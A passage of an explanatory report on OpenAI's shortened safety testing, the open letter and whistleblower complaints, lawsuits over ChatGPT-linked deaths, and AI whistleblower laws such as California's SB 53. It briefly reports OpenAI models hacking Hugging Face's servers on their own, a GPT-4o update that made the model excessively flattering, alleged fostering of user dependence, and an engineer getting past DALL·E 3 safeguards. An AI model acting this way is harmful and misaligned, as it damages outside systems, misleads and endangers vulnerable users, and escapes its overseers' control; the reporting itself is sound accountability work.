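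The *Financial Times* published the strongest evidence against lasting improvement in April 2025. Citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's tests, it reported that staff and outside groups now had only days to assess new models. Some testers of o3, a successor to o1, had less than a week. Testers of GPT-4, released in March 2023, had had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the work. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

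Six months and a few days are not quite comparable, because OpenAI also spent the months before GPT-4's release teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, and its testers were still working out what to look for. By 2025 they had ready-made tests and a similar earlier model to compare with. But automated tests help mainly with dangers that somebody has already thought of. Standard tests by definition miss an ability that takes two months to discover, and newer models had more abilities that could go unnoticed.

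Four days after the article, OpenAI revised its rules. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. Every model covered by the rules now had to go through automated "scalable evaluations". Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or work by outside experts, would follow only if the Safety Advisory Group wanted more evidence. OpenAI had dealt with the conflict between testing and launch dates mainly by making the tests faster, and it still set no minimum testing period.

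An automated test run on every model may catch more than an exhausting human study run in nine days. The revised rules also let employees request a summary of the test results and report suspected violations. But the automated tests measure proxies for dangerous abilities, and the group facing the launch date decides whether to investigate further.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, saying that it did not meet the definition of severe harm and that the company would handle the risk through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. Persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o had scored above low, so under the new rules the disputed result would not have affected its release. The company also said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it announced the change publicly and that the change did not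 meaningfully increase the overall risk. The clause is narrow, but in adopting it OpenAI openly accepted that a competitor's release could change its standards, after denying in 2024 that a competitor could change even its release dates.

OpenAI also promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model. This is useful to outsiders if the findings come out at launch, but OpenAI published those for GPT-4o twelve weeks after launch.

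By 2026 OpenAI's rules had to cover models that could do real damage. In July the company disclosed that two of its models had hacked another company on their own. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that outside experts thought the models might have reached the level at which the rules required OpenAI to pause development. In August OpenAI delayed a model called Astra because hackers might use it to outpace defenders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This was a change from GPT-4o, whose release date OpenAI's leaders had refused to move. But the danger was also far more obvious this time, which explains the delay much better than the *Post*'s story does.

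### The lawsuits over deaths and dependence

Adam Raine's parents also used the account of the hurried tests in a lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Adam, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed that August, his parents allege that GPT-4o made him dependent on it, drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google, and that the company therefore cut months of planned safety testing to one week.

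The *Post* reported the single week of testing, and the motive matches *Fortune*'s account. Neither article reported that months of testing had been planned. The preparedness representative said only that he had realised in April that time would be tight.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its court reply that November. It said Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, had violated its terms by bypassing its safeguards, and had been urged by the chatbot to seek help more than 100 times. The same month, lawyers filed seven more cases in California. Four were about people who had died by suicide, and the other three were about people who said ChatGPT had fed delusions or caused a breakdown. In their announcement, the lawyers repeated that OpenAI had compressed its tests into a week, and quoted the word "squeezed".

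During the week of tests, the preparedness team checked whether GPT-4o could help someone build a weapon, break into computers, sway voters or act on its own, but not how it would treat a lonely or suicidal person over several months. Six more months of hacking tests would not have revealed that. The persuasion tests came closest, but they measured whether strangers changed their political opinions.

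OpenAI did look at these harms in other ways. Outside red teamers covered self-harm, among other subjects. The system card also has a section on "emotional reliance", which reports that some early testers used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI called these cases apparently benign and said it would study the effects over longer periods. This section may be more useful to the families than the *Post*'s article, because it shows that within three months of the launch the company had recognised that users might become dependent.

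The version people used also matters, because OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o under the same name. An update on 25 April 2025 made the model so flattering and agreeable that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later admitted that its checks before release had not specifically measured this tendency, and that it had gone ahead although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. This episode matches the harms alleged in court much more closely than anything reported about May 2024. But it cannot explain every case, since Adam Raine died two weeks before that update. He too, however, was using a later version than the one OpenAI had tested for its launch.

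The revised framework would not have caught the update that made the model more flattering either. It applied to new frontier models and to updates that made a model significantly more capable or changed how people could use it, and a change in a model's manner normally doesn't do either.

To show that the rushed week contributed to a death, a family would have to prove that longer testing would have exposed the problem, that OpenAI would have fixed it, and that the fix would have remained in place through later updates. Each step is possible, but the *Post*'s account supports none directly. The account is more useful as evidence of the company's attitude. If managers would not move a date for the tests they described as vital, a jury might doubt that they took more care over risks they considered less serious. The families can also argue that such a tight schedule must have left less time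 for other safety work, which is plausible but is not what the three sources said.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. It has not conceded that this weakness caused anyone's death, and no court is known to have found that the shortened tests caused a death. A newspaper's anonymous sources would not prove much at trial. The families' lawyers would need the test records, the messages between the safety teams and Murati, and sworn testimony from the people who worked that week.

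## What came of the open letter, the complaints and the testimony?

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Over the following year, insiders also took their concerns to Congress, the courts and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. A Microsoft engineer had already written to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. Companies have largely met one of the letter's four requests. Neither regulator is known to have published a result.

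Six of the open letter's thirteen signers were anonymous. All six were from OpenAI, and four still worked there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company who gave his name. OpenAI had already dropped its ban on criticism, so the contract alone doesn't explain why its current staff withheld their names. The signers wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", and people with a salary and unsold equity had a lot to lose even if they broke no agreement.

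### The four requests

The signers asked AI companies to promise four things:

1. They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
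4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

**Criticism and equity.** OpenAI and Anthropic had both begun to meet the letter's first request before it appeared, and OpenAI promised equal treatment in share sales later that month. In October 2024 Anthropic promised in its published safety policy that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns. Google DeepMind is not known to have made a similar promise, though it is also not known to have used such clauses routinely.

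The letter's second request was for a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns, one that also reached an outside organisation with relevant expertise. OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline", and it later published its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic's October 2024 policy promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy. Both fall short of the request. The signers wrote "verifiably" because an employee who calls a company's hotline has to trust the company not to trace the call. No company is known to have voluntarily arranged for concerns to reach an outside organisation.

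**Open criticism.** The third request is the hardest to check, because a company can endorse open criticism without tolerating it. Altman wrote in August 2024 that current and former OpenAI employees should "feel comfortable" raising concerns. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, but the researchers and the company disagree about the reasons.

No company is known to have accepted the fourth request, which concerned confidential information. The signers agreed that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, so a company could have reduced the risk of leaks by granting the second request, which was for such a process. But the signers explicitly protected trade secrets only in the third request. In the fourth, they asked people only to avoid releasing confidential information "unnecessarily", and each employee would presumably judge what was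 necessary. The unilateralist's curse is a real objection to this, but a company could have met it by excluding technical secrets and accepting the rest of the request.

The letter probably helped to keep pressure on the companies, but it cannot have caused changes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already begun.

### Did the signers have anything to warn about?

Platformer complained that the press coverage contained hardly any specific allegations, and the same is true of the letter. The signers mentioned inequality, misinformation and the loss of control of AI systems, all of which AI companies had discussed publicly. They explained that "broad confidentiality agreements" prevented them from taking their concerns to anyone except the companies themselves.

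Some of the open letter's signatories had no particular secret in mind. Nanda said when he signed that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers and was supporting the principle. That is a good reason to sign, since people need to agree on rules for disclosure before an emergency, but it means the thirteen signatures don't show that every signatory knew of a hidden danger.

At least one signer, William Saunders, had something specific to disclose. Three months later he told the Senate about security weaknesses he had known of while working at OpenAI. His case supports the signers' explanation, but six signers remain anonymous, and outsiders cannot tell what they knew.

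### The complaint to the SEC

On 1 July 2024, lawyers for one or more OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chairman about a formal complaint they had already filed. They urged the commissioners "to immediately approve an investigation into OpenAI's prior NDAs", according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). The *Post* reported the letter on 13 July, and Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave the Associated Press a copy, saying that legally protected whistleblowers had provided it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

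Unlike most of the insiders' complaints, the one to the SEC concerned something that might be unlawful. The SEC's Rule 21F-17(a) forbids anyone from impeding reports to its staff about possible violations of securities law. A contract can therefore break the rule even if the company has committed no fraud and has never enforced the contract.

The whistleblowers alleged four violations. OpenAI's bans on criticism made no exception for reports to the SEC. Its agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also required staff to keep the agreements themselves secret and to give up the rewards the SEC pays to successful whistleblowers.

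OpenAI replied in July that it had already made "important changes" to remove nondisparagement terms. This addressed only part of the complaint, and fixing a contract does not necessarily prevent a penalty. The whistleblowers cited KBR, an engineering company that the SEC penalised in 2015 even though it agreed to correct its agreements and contact the people who had signed them. OpenAI's private ownership did not matter either, since the SEC had applied the same rule to a private energy company in 2023.

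The SEC is not known to have published any decision about OpenAI's agreements. It usually investigates in private and often closes cases without announcing it, so it may never have opened an investigation, may have been satisfied with OpenAI's new documents, or may still be working on the case. The SEC still enforces the rule. In May 2026 it settled a case against the retailer Foot Locker, whose separation agreements barred former staff from collecting whistleblower rewards, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). The whistleblowers had accused OpenAI of requiring a similar waiver.

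OpenAI's planned share offering could provide an answer. The company confidentially filed its paperwork in June 2026 (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). A company that sells shares to the public has to describe important legal proceedings, but it could leave out an inquiry that closed without a penalty.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

In December 2023, Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, found that he could get past some of the safeguards on DALL·E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's Copilot Designer. On 6 March 2024, he sent letters of complaint to the FTC and a committee of Microsoft's board, describing what he had done since the discovery. The letters are collected in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024).

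Jones reported the flaw to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI, so he did that too. On 14 December he posted a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's directors to suspend DALL·E 3. Microsoft's legal department told his manager that he had to delete it. He deleted it, and he says the department never explained why. In January he wrote to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington state, and he later met Senate staff. In February he described the problem in a post on an internal forum that drew more than 70,000 views. He also met the managers responsible for Copilot Designer.

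When Microsoft would not withdraw the product, Jones asked it to add a warning for users and change the app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". He has a fuller record of trying other routes than most whistleblowers. He also found that the email address for reporting AI problems reached only five people and gave no tracking number, so a complaint could easily be lost.

He told the FTC that the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced sexualised images of women, and gave Microsoft's board more than 200 examples of images he found concerning. Anyone with the app could check his evidence by typing the same words, without seeing a secret document. Publishing most of the examples did little to help people misuse the product.

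Jones may have asked for too much at first. He wanted OpenAI to suspend DALL·E 3 everywhere, but in March he told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of Copilot Designer's problems (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). A narrower request would have been enough unless OpenAI had improved those safeguards in the meantime.

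Within days of the press coverage, Microsoft blocked prompts such as "pro choice" and "four twenty", and the tool began refusing to draw children with assault rifles. It still produced images of violent car crashes and Disney characters, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Microsoft said that it continually adjusts its filters, but it had not blocked these prompts during three months of internal complaints, so publicity is by far the most likely reason for the timing.

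The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter and declined to comment further. No later decision is known, so it is unclear whether the agency thought Microsoft had misled parents. Microsoft's quick changes don't settle the question, because a company may block an embarrassing prompt without having broken the law.

### Letters from Congress

Ten days after the *Post*'s story about GPT-4o appeared, five senators wrote to Altman to ask how OpenAI would keep its public promises about safety, as reported in Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI answered nine days later. It pointed to its outside testers of GPT-4o and gave its broad reading of the promise about computing power. The senators' letter did not force OpenAI to hand over the test records.

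On 1 August, Grassley (2024) sent Altman three narrower questions: whether OpenAI had rewritten its agreements, how many employees had asked permission to give information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced since the start of 2023. The second question was particularly good because the answer would have shown whether OpenAI had ever used the consent requirement that the whistleblowers complained about. The answer to the third might have revealed what the SEC had done with their complaint.

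Grassley's staff had already requested records in two conversations in July. OpenAI had not supplied them when the senator's letter became public, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a reprint of a *Post* article. Grassley gave OpenAI until 15 August to answer. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also wrote to Altman that month, citing press coverage of the open letter and Altman's testimony to the Senate. OpenAI is not known to have published a reply to any of these letters, though it could have answered privately.

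Both sides were sometimes careless with facts. Grassley wrote that several employees had admitted that OpenAI "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols, but the preparedness representative had used "squeezed" only to describe the timing. In August, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had lifted the ban on criticism for "all current and former employees" in May, but in May it had made an exception for people with mutual agreements.

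The letters produced some public commitments. OpenAI told the *Post* that its whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any national, state or local agency. That is more useful to an employee than a general promise of openness, because she could quote it if a manager objected. Senator Chuck Grassley later sponsored a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, and his office cites restrictive agreements as a reason for it.

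### Two witnesses under oath

Saunders and Toner testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024, alongside former employees of Google and Meta. Saunders had worked at OpenAI for three years, most recently on the Superalignment team, before resigning that February.

Saunders (2024) made the most important new claim. He wrote in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that, for long periods, vulnerabilities "would have allowed me or hundreds of other engineers" to get around OpenAI's access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Unlike the 2023 intrusion, this supports Aschenbrenner's warning about model weights, because an outside spy might have needed to take over only one engineer's account to steal them.

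Saunders and Aschenbrenner had worked on the same team, so they may have learned of the same weaknesses from the same people. OpenAI has published nothing that confirms or refutes the claim. Saunders gave no dates and did not explain how a theft would have worked. Omitting those details makes his account harder to verify, but it was the responsible way to describe a security problem in public.

He also said such problems lasted because OpenAI valued what it called "research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow its researchers. He said the company often told customers when a product would ship before working out how much safety testing it could fit in. His account matches what other staff said about GPT-4o.

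Other parts of his testimony were forecasts or readings of public documents, though his experience made these opinions worth hearing. He thought there was at least a 10% chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years. He also told the senators that OpenAI's new o1 model was the first to show steps towards biological weapons risk, but OpenAI released o1 seven months after he left, and he had no inside knowledge of it.

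Toner, a former director, disclosed less, because confidentiality in effect limited her to discussing what journalists had already published. When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked what had taught her that internal safeguards were fragile, she answered that "there's now been enough public reporting" to give examples. She then described Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in India, a release she said had reached tens of thousands of users, and the launch of GPT-4o. The India release dated from her time on the board, but she knew of the GPT-4o launch only from later accounts.

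Toner's most useful answer helped OpenAI. Senator Josh Hawley read out Altman's 2023 statement that the company conducted extensive tests, brought in outside experts and made its models safer before release, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said it was "possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way", according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), and that the real questions were how much testing was enough and who decided. She had reason to dislike Altman and could have called the statement false, so her restraint makes her other claims more credible. Her point also explains why so many of these disputes have no clear answer, since a company can do everything Altman listed without doing enough of it.

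*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) asks Congress for independent audits and for rules requiring companies to report their tests. Saunders and the other witnesses made similar requests. The hearing ended without a finding on whether their accounts of the companies were true, as is normal for Congress.

### Balaji and the use of copyrighted text

Suchir Balaji worked at OpenAI for nearly four years and helped gather the internet text used to train GPT-4. In October 2024 he told the *New York Times* that he believed the company had broken copyright law. OpenAI replied that the fair use doctrine protected its training on publicly available material.

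OpenAI had already said publicly that it could not build leading models without copyrighted work, so the dispute was over whether training on it was legal. American courts weigh four factors when deciding whether copying is fair use, including its effect on the market for the original. In an essay on his website, Balaji argued that ChatGPT competes with the sources it learned from. He cited research showing that visits to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, had fallen after ChatGPT's release.

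Balaji was a researcher rather than a lawyer, and anybody could have made this argument from public information. His inside knowledge mattered more to the *Times*, which was already suing OpenAI. In November 2024 its lawyers told the court that he probably had relevant documents. He died that month, and the San Francisco medical examiner ruled his death a suicide.

Later rulings only partly support Balaji's view. In June 2025 two federal judges in California decided, in separate cases, that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training their models. But the judge in Meta's case also wrote, in an argument close to Balaji's, that training without permission would often be illegal because the resulting models could flood the market with competing work. Neither case involved OpenAI, and whether training is fair use depends heavily on the evidence of market harm in each case.

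### Twelve former employees go to court

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit as "friends of the court", people who are not parties but offer information that may help the judge. The law professor Lawrence Lessig submitted it for them (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Four of the twelve, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, had also signed the open letter. All twelve gave their names, which some signers of the letter had not done.

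OpenAI was then planning a restructuring that would have ended the charity's control of the business. The former employees argued that if the charity agreed to give up control, "that would fundamentally violate its mission", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). They said that OpenAI's leaders had used the charity's control to recruit them. Outsiders could not supply this kind of evidence, because it concerns what managers told their own staff.

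One of them, Todor Markov, also accused Altman of misleading employees about how much he had known of the exit agreements, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. This adds testimony about what Altman knew, which remains unresolved. But Markov had since joined Anthropic, and his opinion of Altman is weaker evidence than an email would be.

The judge refused to accept the brief because it "contains factual assertions and does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues", according to her order, quoted in the forum post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*. At that stage she was deciding whether Musk's claims were legally sound enough to continue, and had no reason to weigh the new facts that made the brief a disclosure, so her refusal did not mean that she disbelieved them. Campbell, one of the twelve, later gave evidence to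 the jury as an ordinary witness, which is how courts normally hear facts.

The former employees got much of what they wanted anyway. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end the charity's control, and it completed a revised restructuring that October. The attorneys general of California and Delaware deserve more of the credit than the brief does. California's had been investigating for about eighteen months by then, starting long before the former employees went to court. In his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said he had negotiated concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets. Nine former employees had joined more than 30 signers of a letter asking both attorneys general, who could block the plan, to intervene, according to another article by Goldman (2025).

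How much control the charity kept is disputed. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critique published a year after the deal, argues that nearly the same people run the charity and the business. Nine of the charity's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, whom the old board had considered in 2023 and who joined in September 2026, a few weeks before a deadline in the agreement with California.

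### Were official routes better than the press?

Reporters got results sooner. The comparison below uses the cases in which outsiders can see both a disclosure and what followed.

| Route | Speed | New information for the public | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vox on exit contracts | OpenAI changed its terms within five days | Full documents | Release of most former staff |
| *Post* on GPT-4o | Senators wrote within ten days | Test schedule and staff complaints | Promises of more time, with little sign of lasting change |
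| Open letter | Immediate coverage | Very little | More attention to whistleblower protection |
| SEC complaint | No known decision after 29 months | Alleged contract violations | None known from the SEC |
| FTC letter | No known decision after 33 months | Examples that anyone could test | Microsoft blocked some prompts after press coverage |
| Letters from Congress | One reply in nine days, others not known | OpenAI's account of its policies | Public commitments |
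| Senate testimony | Seven months after Saunders resigned | Weak access controls | No finding |
| Former employees' brief | Refused within weeks | What managers had told staff | None from the court |

Saunders's testimony was in some ways stronger than the *Post*'s reporting. He gave his name, took an oath and faced questions from senators, while the *Post*'s sources were anonymous. Vox had stronger evidence than either because it published the contracts. Documents and examples that people could test for themselves led to changes faster than testimony did, however they were disclosed.

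The routes also depended on each other. Grassley and the other senators relied on newspaper reports, and Toner used them to explain what she could not otherwise discuss. Jones's letter to the FTC gave journalists a better story about Copilot Designer, because a complaint to a regulator is more newsworthy than an internal forum post. Reporters therefore do not deserve all the credit for changes that followed such a complaint.

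Judging disclosures by their visible effect favours those made to the press, because a news story is public from the first day, while a regulator can privately persuade a company to rewrite its contracts. In August 2024, a month after the whistleblowers' letter to the SEC, OpenAI said it had "updated our documents". The complaint may have contributed to that update, or OpenAI may have been finishing changes it began in May.

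Regulators and courts, unlike reporters, can also compel people to produce documents and answer questions. Of these cases, only Musk's lawsuit is publicly known to have used that power much. His lawyers obtained depositions from Sutskever and Murati, which revealed more about how OpenAI was run than the open letter, the complaints and the Senate hearing combined. But this evidence came out more than a year after the hearing, and only because Musk, a billionaire with his own dispute with OpenAI, was willing to pay for the case.

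## Are insiders better protected than they were in 2023?

Since 2023, safety staff at large AI companies in California have gained legal protection for warning a manager or an official of a possible catastrophe. The protection is narrow and excludes directors, contractors and anyone who goes to a reporter. Congress is not known to have passed a similar law by early December 2026. OpenAI dismissed four people that year in disputes that touched on safety, and it is doubtful that California's new law would help any of them.

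### Dangers that broke no law

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has instead passed laws for particular kinds of wrongdoing, often after a scandal. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron collapsed and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. Warnings about AI safety generally fall outside these laws, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). One federal law protects government employees who warn of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it doesn't cover employees of private companies.

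State law was not much better. Most states protect only people who report lawbreaking, with New York the main exception. In California, where OpenAI is based, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who tell a superior or a government agency about something they reasonably believe is illegal. It does not protect contractors, or employees who report a danger that is legal.

This mattered at OpenAI, where little of the disputed conduct was clearly illegal. An employee who thought a week was too short to test GPT-4o, for example, could cite only a framework that OpenAI had written for itself.

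### What California changed

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It turned some of the companies' voluntary promises into legal duties and gave some employees a right to report dangers even when no law has been broken.

The duties apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Breaking one of these duties now violates state law, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. This may be the law's most useful effect. An employee who knows that her company skipped a test it had promised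 in its framework can now report that to the state attorney general.

In January 2026 the Institute could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI had enough revenue to count as a large one. The list has almost certainly grown since then, but companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, so some employees may not know whether the law applies to their employer.

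The right to report a danger that breaks no law is more restricted. Only "covered employees" have it, and the statute, as published by FindLaw, defines them as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This could be read broadly to include everyone who works on information security, since these incidents include harmful thefts of model weights, or narrowly to include only a few members of a safety team. A court may have to decide which reading is correct.

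Legislators narrowed the bill late in the process, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. One change removed contractors from its protections, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. This is a significant gap because AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models and evaluate their safety.

The danger must also be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

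1. give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
3. escape the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in the incident that the company disclosed in July 2026. The law covers attacks by a model acting alone, but an employee who had foreseen this one and warned the attorney general would have needed reasonable cause to expect more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties, which few people could show in advance. An attack directed by a person would not have counted under this heading, however large it was. The deaths over which families are suing OpenAI would not qualify either, because they happened one at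 a time and making users dependent is not on the law's list.

Under a high threshold, an employee who misjudges the size of a risk may lose her protection. The Institute expects this uncertainty to discourage reporting, and notes that New York's law covers significant harm to even one person. Officials could not investigate every worry about a chatbot, which is a reason for a high threshold, but they can easily set weak reports aside.

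### Where an employee can go, and what she can win

A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a "federal authority", someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. She may also use a state hotline, according to the text of the statute on FindLaw, which does not mention reporters, the public or independent evaluators. The Institute warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, and several of OpenAI's critics took their concerns to them.

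Large developers must also run an internal process for anonymous reports. They must give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and show the reports and the company's responses to officers and directors at least once a quarter. They do not have to show a report to an officer or director accused in it.

A process like this might have helped OpenAI's outside directors in 2023. But it covers only catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53, so they would not have learned from it about the launch of ChatGPT or who owned the Startup Fund.

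The process also falls short of the "verifiably anonymous" one that the signers of the 2024 open letter wanted. Under SB 53 the company runs the process, and the Institute thinks the company could probably work out who wrote a report, especially if only a small group had access to the information. The law does not explicitly forbid the company from trying. An employee may use the process if she believes her report in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause to believe it. An employee with a sincere belief but weak evidence could therefore use the process properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if her manager found out and punished her.

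The remedies in court are fairly strong. An employee has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. A judge can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. The court can also make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

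The state's labour commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation, which a business with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every eleven minutes. A large developer has more reason to fear a lawsuit, in which it might have to produce documents.

### Three proposals in Congress

Six U.S. senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of casualties for such a danger. It would also protect those who report any security lapse that might let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system.

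The bill would protect disclosures to regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress and people inside the company. Someone who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A successful claim would bring reinstatement, double back pay and compensation. Back pay may be only a small part of what an AI researcher loses, so the bill's value to researchers would depend heavily on whether courts compensated them for lost equity. No contract could waive these rights or force an employee into private arbitration first.

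Sayidali and colleagues call this the strongest of the current proposals, mainly because an employee would not need to identify a broken law. They describe it as protecting people who disclose a danger, but the text is slightly narrower. It requires that the company failed to respond to the danger, or at least that the employee reasonably believed it had failed to. An employee who writes to a senator the day after discovering a problem, before telling her manager, might find it hard to argue that the company had failed to respond.

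The bill has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which Grassley does not chair. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page still listed it as in committee in July 2026. In August, the law firm Steptoe's selective *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) included only one enacted AI law, on sexual images published without consent. If Congress does not pass Grassley's bill before its term ends in January 2027, the bill will expire and have to be reintroduced.

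In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons filed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which gave it a better chance of a vote because Congress passes a defense bill every year. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered them. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress had not finished the bill in early December, and it was unclear whether the final text would include the amendment.

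Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a much broader draft that June, *The Great American AI Act* (2026). It would prohibit retaliation and create a confidential system through which any member of the public, including former employees and outside evaluators, could report a critical safety incident to a federal official. The official would have to review reports from AI companies but not those from the public.

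The draft could also weaken California's SB 53. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." That bar appears to cover SB 53's reporting duties. It may not cover the law's employment rules, but they would lose much of their value if companies no longer had state duties to break. The draft's own safety duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. It was still a discussion draft, and neither chamber is known to have voted on it by December.

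### Europe's channel and the companies' own policies

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors, former staff, board members, and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. It also protects people who go public, mainly if official reports have failed or the danger to the public is imminent. This is close to what the open letter's signers asked companies to accept, and it goes further than any American proposal.

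The European Commission opened an online channel in November 2025 for anonymous reports about breaches of the EU's AI Act. From August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive was due to protect people who made such reports. An engineer in San Francisco could presumably send a report, but European employment law would do little to protect her if an American employer dismissed her, so the channel is much more useful to staff in the companies' European offices.

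OpenAI and Anthropic have also published policies on raising concerns, but companies can rewrite these, and employees may find it hard to enforce a broken promise. Under SB 53, a large developer must keep any such promise it puts in its published framework. The law also requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights, through a permanent notice at work or in writing every year. These notices are a clear improvement on the secrecy of OpenAI's old exit terms.

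### The four cases under the new rules

The table below applies SB 53 and the Senate bill to the events of 2023 and 2024 as if both had been in force. This may overstate the protection SB 53 would have given, since OpenAI's models at that time were probably too small to make it a frontier developer.

| Person and act | SB 53 and section 1102.5 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Outside directors, who dismissed Altman and announced why | No, because they were not employees | Probably not, for the same reason |
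| Sutskever, director and employee, who sent the board a memo | Doubtful, because he mainly alleged dishonesty | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Aschenbrenner, employee, who sent directors a security memo | Uncertain. Section 1107.1(a) applies only if he was a covered employee and the danger was catastrophic | Probably, under section 3(a)(3), as a report of a security vulnerability |
| Aschenbrenner, who shared a planning document with outside researchers | No | No |
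| Kokotajlo, departing employee, who refused to sign | Only in part. Section 1107.1(a) bars contracts that block reports to officials | Only in part. Section 3(c) stops contracts from waiving the right to report |
| Current staff who complained internally about GPT-4o's tests | Probably, under section 1102.5, if they reasonably believed OpenAI had broken its framework | Possibly, under section 3(a)(3), if they saw a specific danger |
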